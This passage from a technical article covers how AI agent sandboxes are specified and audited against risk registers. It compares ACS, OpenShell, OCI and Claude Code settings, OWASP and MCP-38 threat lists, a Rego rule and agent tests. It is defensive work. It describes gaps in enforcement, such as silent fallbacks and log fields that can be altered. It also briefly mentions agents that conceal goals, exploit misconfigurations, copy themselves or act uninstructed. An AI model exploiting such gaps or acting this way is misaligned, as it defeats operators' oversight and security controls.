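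Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* instead applies policies within the agent's loop. Its manifest names up to eight points in the loop, such as just before a tool call or just after the model replies. At each point, the program that runs the agent sends ACS a snapshot of the current state. ACS evaluates a policy, usually written in a rule language such as Rego or Cedar, and returns a verdict: allow, warn, deny, ask for approval, or replace the content with a changed version. The program then has to carry out the verdict. The project is still in public preview, and details of the manifest may change, according to its overview.

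| | Sandbox-runtime settings | OpenShell policy | OCI configuration | ACS manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The command that someone starts with the file | The whole agent; named programs for network rules | The processes in one container | A named tool or a point in the agent's loop |
| Files | Paths to hide, and paths to make writable | Read-only and writable paths | Read-only and writable mounts | Only what appears in a tool's arguments or results |
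| Network | Domain names | Hosts, ports, HTTP methods and paths, MCP tool names | Separate or shared network, but no list of sites | Only what appears in a tool's arguments or results |
| Credentials | Files to hide; Claude Code can also hide or mask variables | Which stored credential goes to which site | Environment variables, with their values | Nothing specific |
| Anything not listed | Readable, but not writable or reachable over the network | Refused | Varies by field | Depends on the policy; errors lead to denial |

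An operator could use these formats together, with ACS to check tool calls, OpenShell to restrict the agent's connections and an OCI file to start the container the agent runs in. But the three files would then describe overlapping limits, and a change to one may require changes to the others.

### When a line is missing

The last row of the table causes the most trouble, because reviewers tend to look at what a file contains, not what it leaves out. Omissions are hardest to interpret in Open Container Initiative (OCI) configurations, where leaving out a line can either remove access or grant it. A host directory that isn't on the list of mounts doesn't appear in the container. But if the file doesn't list a network namespace, the container must share the runtime's network, which is often the host's. The container's own files are also writable unless the author sets `readonly` to true.

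For system calls, an omission is safer. According to comments in a Google-hosted copy of runc's source code, a filter permits only the processor's native type of call unless its author lists others. On a 64-bit machine, leaving that list empty would therefore block the 32-bit calls that complicated Docker's response to Copy Fail.

An empty list can be ambiguous too. GitLab reported that sandbox-runtime once failed to enforce an empty list of domains. OpenShell rejects an empty list of request rules, so the file's author has to choose between full access and particular rules.

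Sometimes the file is correct but the system can't apply it. OpenShell's default setting for Landlock is `best_effort`. If the kernel doesn't support Landlock, OpenShell logs a warning and continues without it. If one listed path is missing, OpenShell skips that path and enforces the rest. The alternative, `hard_requirement`, stops the sandbox from starting in either case. NVIDIA considers the default appropriate for most deployments. That seems right for missing paths, which are common and harmless. But starting a sandbox with no Landlock rules is a much more serious failure, and unfortunately one setting controls both.

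Claude Code has a similar weakness when it masks part of a file. The user supplies a pattern for the secret, and Claude Code replaces the matching text with a placeholder. On Linux, if the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the original file by default. A small change in how a program stores its token could therefore expose the token even if the sandbox's settings stay the same. Users who are unsure of the pattern can tell Claude Code to block the file instead.

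A reviewer also has to know which files are in force, and the only reliable record of a sandbox's limits is the set that the system reports as active. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives the example of a company that lets commands write to `/opt/company-tools` and a user who adds `~/.kube`. Claude Code combines the two lists, so neither file alone shows everything a command can write to. Some protections, such as the ban on changing Claude Code's own configuration, are built in and appear in no settings file. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that an operator using OpenShell can change the network rules while the sandbox is running.

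### Tool arguments and earlier events

OpenShell can allow some requests to a domain and block others, which a list of allowed domains can't do. Its `read-write` setting for web services permits the HTTP methods that create and change things but not `DELETE`. GitHub's tokens can't grant permission to create and change files without also granting permission to delete them, so here the sandbox can be stricter than the key. OpenShell can also read the body of a GraphQL request to permit queries and block changes.

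For MCP servers that the agent reaches over the web, OpenShell can permit or refuse individual tools by name, but it cannot yet check the arguments passed to a tool. For example, a policy could allow a tool that writes files but could not restrict that tool to writing the README.

ACS can check a tool call's arguments. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to people outside the company, so a short policy checks the recipient's address before each `send_email` call and denies the call if the address is external. Similarly, the documentation agent's policy could allow a fetch only if the requested address appears in the manual's index.

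However, ACS checks the call that the model makes, not what the tool's code does next. A request to the dishonest maps server looks like any other request for directions, so an ACS policy would probably allow it. AgentBox blocked that server when its code tried to contact a new address. AgentBox let the redirected cryptocurrency transfer through, but an ACS policy with a list of permitted recipients could have refused it. These cases are a good reason to use both kinds of limit when money or confidential data is involved.

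Microsoft's main argument for ACS is that the safety of a tool call can depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. A Slack token that is safe for posting a meeting summary becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control can't distinguish the two cases, because the token and the request are the same. With ACS, the agent's program can label the data it has read, the manifest can give each tool a clearance, and a policy then compares the labels with the clearance.

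Applied strictly, this policy would stop the documentation agent from doing its job. The source code is confidential and the manual's site is public, so the policy would block every fetch once the agent had read any code. The user would have to relax the rule and rely on a narrower check, such as the one against the manual's index.

The policy also relies on the agent's program to supply accurate labels. ACS keeps no memory between calls, so if the program fails to record that the model read a confidential file, the policy can't account for it. Microsoft describes the verdicts as deterministic, but a verdict can change if its inputs change, such as when another model helps classify the content and gives a different answer.

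### Key scopes and purposes

A specification can control where a key goes without recording what the key can do. In Claude Code, a user can mask a GitHub token and name the hosts that may receive the real one. If the user names no hosts, the proxy sends the real token to any permitted domain that a command uses it with. OpenShell can tie a stored credential to one site. Neither tool's file shows whether the token can read one repository or rewrite all of them, because GitHub keeps that information. A developer could replace a read-only token with a classic one without changing the specification.

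An OCI file lists environment variables with their values, so a key passed as an environment variable appears in the file as plain text. Anyone who shares the file for review, or stores it with the project's code, also shares the key.

No format can express why the agent makes a request, so none can distinguish a page the user needs from one the agent requests because of an injected instruction. The English description in AgentBound's manifest is the closest any of these files comes to stating a purpose. It can help a person notice that a file-reading tool does not need microphone access, but AgentBox does not enforce it.

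## Checking a sandbox specification against a risk register

None of these formats records why a limit exists. If the documentation agent's file tool has network access a year from now, its manifest will not show whether someone added the permission by mistake or accepted the risk. Many organisations keep such decisions in a risk register, a list of risks with their likelihood, impact, treatment and owner. An auditor can compare the register with the sandbox specification to find risks that no setting addresses and permissions that nobody has justified. A program can do part of this comparison, but people still have to match most register entries to sandbox settings.

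### What a register entry contains

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a template for risk registers. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (2025) includes invented examples, including one about ransomware, software that locks an organisation out of its own data.

| Field | What it records | Ransomware example |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A number for referring to the risk | 2 |
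| Priority | Importance relative to other entries | 1 |
| Risk description | What could happen, and to what | An outside attacker makes the financial systems unavailable |
| Risk category | A theme shared with similar risks | System and information integrity |
| Likelihood | The chance of this happening before any response | 0.9 |
| Impact | The consequences without a further response | 0.9 |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | 80% (high) |
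| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Mitigate |
| Response cost | The estimated cost | $3.7 million |
| Response description | What the organisation will do | Divide up the internal network; improve backups |
| Risk owner | The person accountable | A named person, with a deputy |
| Status | The current state of the entry | Open |

In NIST's examples, exposure is likelihood multiplied by impact. Here both are 0.9, so exposure is 0.81, which NIST gives as 80%. Another entry, for a computer stolen from a reception area, has a likelihood of 0.75 but an impact of only 0.1. Its exposure is 7.5%, so the organisation accepts the risk and spends nothing on it.

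Residual risk is the risk left after the response takes effect. The template has no column for it, but NIST allows organisations to add one. They can also keep a longer record for each entry, with the assumptions, the people who made the decision and the date of the next review. Sandbox test results would fit in that record.

A company with hundreds of agents may need to check its sandbox specification against a risk register, because a permission that seems minor for one agent can matter a great deal when they all have it. A developer with one agent has little need for this check. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, describes how technology risk registers can feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise.

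### Published lists of agent risks

An organisation can take its first register entries from a published list. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released one for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) presents the list, developed with more than 100 specialists, as a starting point. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced the list, pairs six of the ten risks with an example incident. The descriptions below also draw on TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, and the last column is a rough guide to what a sandbox can contribute.

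| Code | Risk | What sandbox settings can do |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack: hostile content changes what the agent tries to do | Limit the damage |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse: a legitimate tool does harm, sometimes because it has too many permissions | Remove unnecessary permissions |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse: an agent leaks or misuses credentials | Keep keys away from tools |
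| ASI04 | Supply chain vulnerabilities: a tool, prompt or plugin is compromised | Limit what the bad component can reach |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution: unsafe code runs without isolation or review | Isolate the code |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning: planted text affects later behaviour | Very little |
| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents: forged messages mislead them | Restrict who can connect, but not what they write |
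| ASI08 | Cascading failures: one false signal spreads through automated systems | Restrict some connections |
| ASI09 | Exploitation of human trust: a convincing explanation wins approval for a harmful action | Nothing once the person has approved it |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents: an agent conceals its behaviour or acts on its own goals | Apply the same limits whatever its goals |

These categories are broad, and a register entry needs a specific scenario. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) give a more detailed list for the Model Context Protocol in *MCP-38*. They asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust in each part of the protocol, compared the answers with existing security frameworks, and dropped any threat that nobody had demonstrated in a laboratory or a real incident. They sorted the remaining 38 threats into five groups by the type of remedy needed.

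Each of the 38 threats maps to at least one OWASP agentic risk, but some of the matches are awkward. MCP-08, in which a file tool lets someone read outside the intended directory, appears only under ASI05, unexpected code execution. Reading a private file doesn't require running code, so an auditor who looked for file permissions under tool misuse would miss it.

Such lists also go out of date quickly. MCP-38 appeared in March 2026 and maps its threats to the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications, but a 2026 edition is already out. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems with a new index of attacks on agents, and it is accepting comments until December 18.

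### Linking a risk to a control

A control is a safeguard, such as restricting who can change a file. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) catalogues controls and gives each a short code. The ransomware entry cites one of them, AC-4, for dividing up the internal network. It also cites PR.IR-01 from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists outcomes an organisation should achieve.

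PR.IR-01 also appears in recent guidance on agents from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends a strict network allowlist where possible and cites PR.IR-01 for it. For least privilege, the guidance cites PR.AA-05. (The title uses "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to write that in place of "artificial intelligence".)

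These shared codes give a published link between a register entry and a type of sandbox limit, but they don't specify a particular setting. The guidance also cites PR.IR-01 for using single-use infrastructure, restricting communication between agents, and blocking channels through which a model could copy itself. If a register entry contains only the code, an auditor can't tell which of these measures the organisation has taken.

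OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 risks to controls in 25 frameworks. An auditor can use it instead of mapping these by hand, but someone still has to translate each control into sandbox settings.

NIST intends to do some of this translation in its control overlays. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a complete set of controls and guidance tailored to a particular use. The project plans one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems, according to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October 2026. So far the project lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, so an auditor cannot yet take a finished set of agent controls from it.

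### Turning the control into a rule

Least privilege becomes testable once someone has written down what a tool needs. The web-fetch tool needs only outgoing connections, so its rule can reject a manifest that contains any other capability.

Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source policy engine, takes a JSON document as input and applies rules written in the Rego language. This rule checks the web-fetch tool's AgentBound manifest:

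```
package webfetch

allowed := {"mcp.ac.network.client"}

deny contains msg if {
    some c in input.capabilities
    not c in allowed
    msg := sprintf("not needed: %s", [c])
}

deny contains "no capability list" if {
    not input.capabilities
}
```

The first `deny` block produces a message for each capability in the manifest that is outside the permitted set. If the supplier adds permission to read files in a later version, the check produces "not needed: mcp.ac.filesystem.read", and the organisation can stop the update until someone has reviewed it.

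The second block is easy to forget, but without it, a manifest with a misspelled `capabilities` field would pass. Rego treats any condition that uses a missing field as undefined, and a rule containing that condition has no effect, so no rule would reject the manifest.

A rule can also contain its author's mistake. If the author wrongly believes that the tool needs to write files, the rule will permit writing, and the manifest will pass every time.

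### Four entries for the documentation agent

The table applies four MCP-38 threats to the documentation agent's two manifests and the permissions its user approved.

| Threat | OWASP risk | What the manifests and approvals contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-05: excessive permissions | ASI02 | Reading and writing files for one tool, outgoing connections for the other | No unnecessary capability |
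| MCP-02: credential theft | ASI03 | No permission to read environment variables | Variables protected, but not keys in the source files |
| MCP-32: unrestricted network access | ASI08 | No network for the file tool, one approved site for the other | Narrow on paper, slightly wider in practice |
| MCP-17: harmless tools chained together | ASI02 | File reading in one manifest, outgoing connections in the other | The dangerous combination is present |

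MCP-05 is the simplest case. Shen and colleagues recommend starting each component with no access and granting every capability through a policy file, as AgentBound does. The match with PR.AA-05 is also close, since both concern least privilege. However, an auditor who reads only the manifest would not notice if the user had approved the whole home directory.

For MCP-02, Shen and colleagues list environment variables and configuration files such as `.env` among the places where attackers find credentials. The manifest rules out access to environment variables, but it cannot show whether the approved source directory contains a `.env` or similar file. The auditor would have to search the directory, and repeat the search later, because a developer could add such a file after the audit.

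MCP-32 is the risk that a compromised server uses its network connection to reach other systems. An allowlist is the obvious response, but when a user approves one site, AgentBound's firewall also admits any others at the same IP address. The residual risk therefore depends on how the sandbox enforces the permission, a detail missing from the specification.

MCP-17 is the most instructive because each manifest passes when checked alone, but the two tools together have Willison's whole trifecta. A rule that takes both manifests as input could detect the combination, so an organisation that audits tools one at a time should also check each agent as a whole.

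The sandbox only partly addresses MCP-17. Shen and colleagues place it among the threats that need isolation in the program that runs the agent, so that text from one source cannot control what happens to data from another. Using the register's response types, the owner could mitigate the risk by checking each requested page against the manual's index, or avoid it by downloading the pages beforehand and removing the tool's network access. If the code is already public, the owner could reasonably accept the risk.

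The likelihood, impact and exposure fields for all four entries have to stay blank because none of the published mappings quantifies how a read-only mount or an allowlist changes those values. Bühler and colleagues' tests, in which AgentBox blocked 8 of 14 harmful or vulnerable servers outright, don't justify reducing the likelihood by 57%. The researchers chose those servers to cover different kinds of attack, and an organisation may never meet some of them and may meet others every week. The organisation can still estimate impact from what it knows about its code, such as what a competitor could do with it.

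### Recording the result

NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a set of formats for recording controls and audits in XML, JSON or YAML. An OSCAL results file can contain observations, which record what the auditor examined and how; findings, which record whether the system meets a control's objective; and risks, which can include a status and planned response. The file can link all three, so a reader can trace a claim about residual risk back to the evidence.

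For the documentation agent, one observation could record that the web-fetch manifest contains a single capability. OSCAL marks this method as "examine". If the auditor also ran the tool and confirmed that it could not open a file, that would be a separate observation with the method "test". Someone who later reads the finding can then see whether anybody tried the sandbox or only read its settings.

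OSCAL has no standard term for a writable mount or a permitted domain. An organisation can add its own properties, but another organisation's software won't be able to interpret them.

Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for its Agent Governance Toolkit, defines controls for the EU AI Act, the GDPR and two other frameworks. It links kinds of agent action to those controls and to the evidence each action produces. For example, reading data produces an access log and a data classification. The four default kinds of action don't include writing a file or opening an outside connection, the two permissions that matter most for the documentation agent.

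An audit entry in the draft has a field for the sandbox's identifier, which the toolkit can fill from an environment variable named after OpenShell. An investigator can use the identifier to find out which sandbox a refused action came from. The entry does not include the sandbox's rules, though an optional field can hold the version of the policy behind the decision.

None of these standards links a sandbox setting directly to a risk register entry. NIST's template links register entries to control codes, MCP-38 maps to other threat lists, and Microsoft's draft links actions to regulatory controls.

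The most direct links between sandbox controls and risks are in written advice. NVIDIA's red team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, considers it mandatory to limit outgoing traffic and where an agent can write files, as a defence against indirect prompt injection. For sandbox escape, Shen and colleagues recommend seccomp profiles, read-only file systems and as few privileges as possible. An organisation that wants to check these links automatically has to encode them itself, and should expect to update them as the sandbox format and the risk register change.

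### Whether the limits are in force

In PR.AA-05, the Cybersecurity Framework calls for an organisation to define permissions in a policy, enforce them and review them. Reading a manifest checks only how permissions are defined. Even if the manifest is correct, the sandbox can run without some of the limits it specifies.

By default, OpenShell starts without its Landlock rules if the kernel lacks Landlock, and Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required program is missing. In both cases, the settings file looks the same as on a machine where everything works.

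Sandlock, and OpenShell under its `hard_requirement` setting, refuse to start in a weakened state. This is inconvenient, but it makes the audit much simpler because a running sandbox has at least passed its own start-up checks. If a system can start in a weakened state, the auditor should therefore treat the start-up setting as part of the specification and record any fallback as a risk with an owner.

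Start-up checks can still miss bugs like the one that left sandbox-runtime's empty list of domains unenforced, so an audit also needs tests.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend having both people and AI systems test an agent's controls before deployment. They advise using AI testers only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. They also advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. OpenAI similarly advises companies that controls must remain effective when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

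For the documentation agent, a basic test needs only a few attempts:

- The file tool tries to change a source file, read a file outside the project and open a network connection.
- The web-fetch tool tries to read the source code and contact a site outside the allowlist.
- Both tools then do their normal work, which should succeed.

The last step prevents a broken sandbox from passing, because if a container has lost its network connection, every forbidden request fails but so does the attempt to fetch the manual.

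The test has to run on the kind of machine where the agent will work, because a result from a new Linux kernel may not hold on an older one. A container update can also change the system call filter, so the test is worth repeating after updates as well as after changes to the specification. Like Sandlock's ten checks, these attempts provide little evidence about an attacker who can exploit the kernel.

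### Risks missing from the register

An agent can pass every test and still cause harm through a risk that the register omits. Each published list of risks has gaps because of how it was compiled.

Shen and colleagues began with what an attacker could do, so MCP-38 gives little help with an agent that deletes the wrong cluster job by mistake. They also excluded plausible attacks that nobody had yet demonstrated. This keeps speculation out of the list, but it is risky when models are quickly getting better at finding flaws.

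NIST, NSA and CISA instead concentrate on control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's policies or security measures. Their definition explicitly excludes actions caused by a prompt injection, because an attacker instructed the agent. A register for agents needs entries for both injections and uninstructed actions, because this definition leaves out the former and MCP-38 leaves out much of the overeager behaviour that Lim and Neo measured.

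The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could reasonably have led to an incident but did not. Near-misses are a good source of new entries in the risk register. For example, if the documentation agent tries to edit the source code and the read-only mount stops it, the task instructions may be unclear or a page may contain an injected instruction.

Control frameworks can also have gaps. OWASP compared its agentic list with AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents, and found eight areas, including runtime containment, where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements. An organisation with a weak sandbox could therefore pass an audit against a framework's current requirements.

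No list of security threats will cover everything a particular user cares about. For example, the documentation agent could read an outdated page and write a false statement in the README. This hardly matters for a hobby project, but if engineers use the README to operate medical equipment, the owner should add the risk to the register. The response will be a human review, since the sandbox has to let the agent write to that file.

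### Box-ticking and run-time evidence

Audits of this kind can easily become box-ticking. Staff learn which words satisfy the auditor and fill a spreadsheet with control codes, but nobody checks whether the agent has become any safer. The mapping may even do harm if a manager approves a risky deployment because every row is green.

The score in Microsoft's draft can encourage this because it counts a control as fully met unless a recorded violation refers to it, even if nobody has tested the control. An agent with no monitoring would have no recorded violations and could get a perfect score. The compliance check compares the evidence supplied for an action with the types of evidence required, so an access log could satisfy it even if nobody had read the log.

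Shen and colleagues compared five security scanners for MCP with their list of 38 threats and reported that together the scanners cover at most 18. The codes they list for the five scanners include only ten different threats. A clean scan therefore leaves most of such a register unexamined.

The best reply to the objection is evidence from the running system. A failed attempt to write to the source directory is much harder to produce by mistake than a tick beside "least privilege", and it gives the risk's owner something specific to dispute. Even a skeptical engineer may then find the mapping useful for deciding which tests to run first.

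Logs of refused actions can add to this evidence after the day of the test. Microsoft's draft has an event type for blocked tool calls that records the time and, optionally, the agent, action, resource, decision and policy. A cluster of refusals may indicate an attack, a misunderstanding by the model or a permission that the tool needs but lacks. Missing permissions are worth finding early because they may lead the user to turn the sandbox off.

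A log must also be hard to alter. The draft links audit entries with SHA-256, a function that produces a short fingerprint of any data. Each entry's fingerprint covers several of its own fields and the previous entry's fingerprint:

hᵢ = SHA-256(fields of entry i, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes an old log entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and recalculating the fingerprint breaks the link to the next entry. Anyone able to rewrite the whole file could also recalculate every later fingerprint, so the operator should keep a copy of a recent fingerprint on another machine.

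In the current version, the fingerprint does not cover the policy's decision, the policy version or the sandbox identifier, so someone could change "deny" to "allow" in the decision field without breaking the chain. Microsoft warns implementers not to rely on several uncovered fields, including the policy version, to detect tampering, and plans to cover those fields in version 1.1. Until then, an auditor who needs to prove which policy was active should look for a second record.

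Logs can also lose events. Microsoft doesn't want logging to slow the agent down, so when the queue of events waiting for export is full (1,024 events by default), the toolkit discards the oldest. The toolkit must count the events it discards, and an auditor should ask for that count before concluding from the log that nothing happened.

A log with no refusals is ambiguous even if it is complete, because the agent may have stayed within its limits or the limits may have been missing. The log may also be incomplete, for example if the kernel refused a file operation and the tool handled the error without reporting it to the program that keeps the log. The operator can check by making a forbidden request at a known time. If the request succeeds, the limit is not in force. If it fails but leaves no record, the log is missing refusals.
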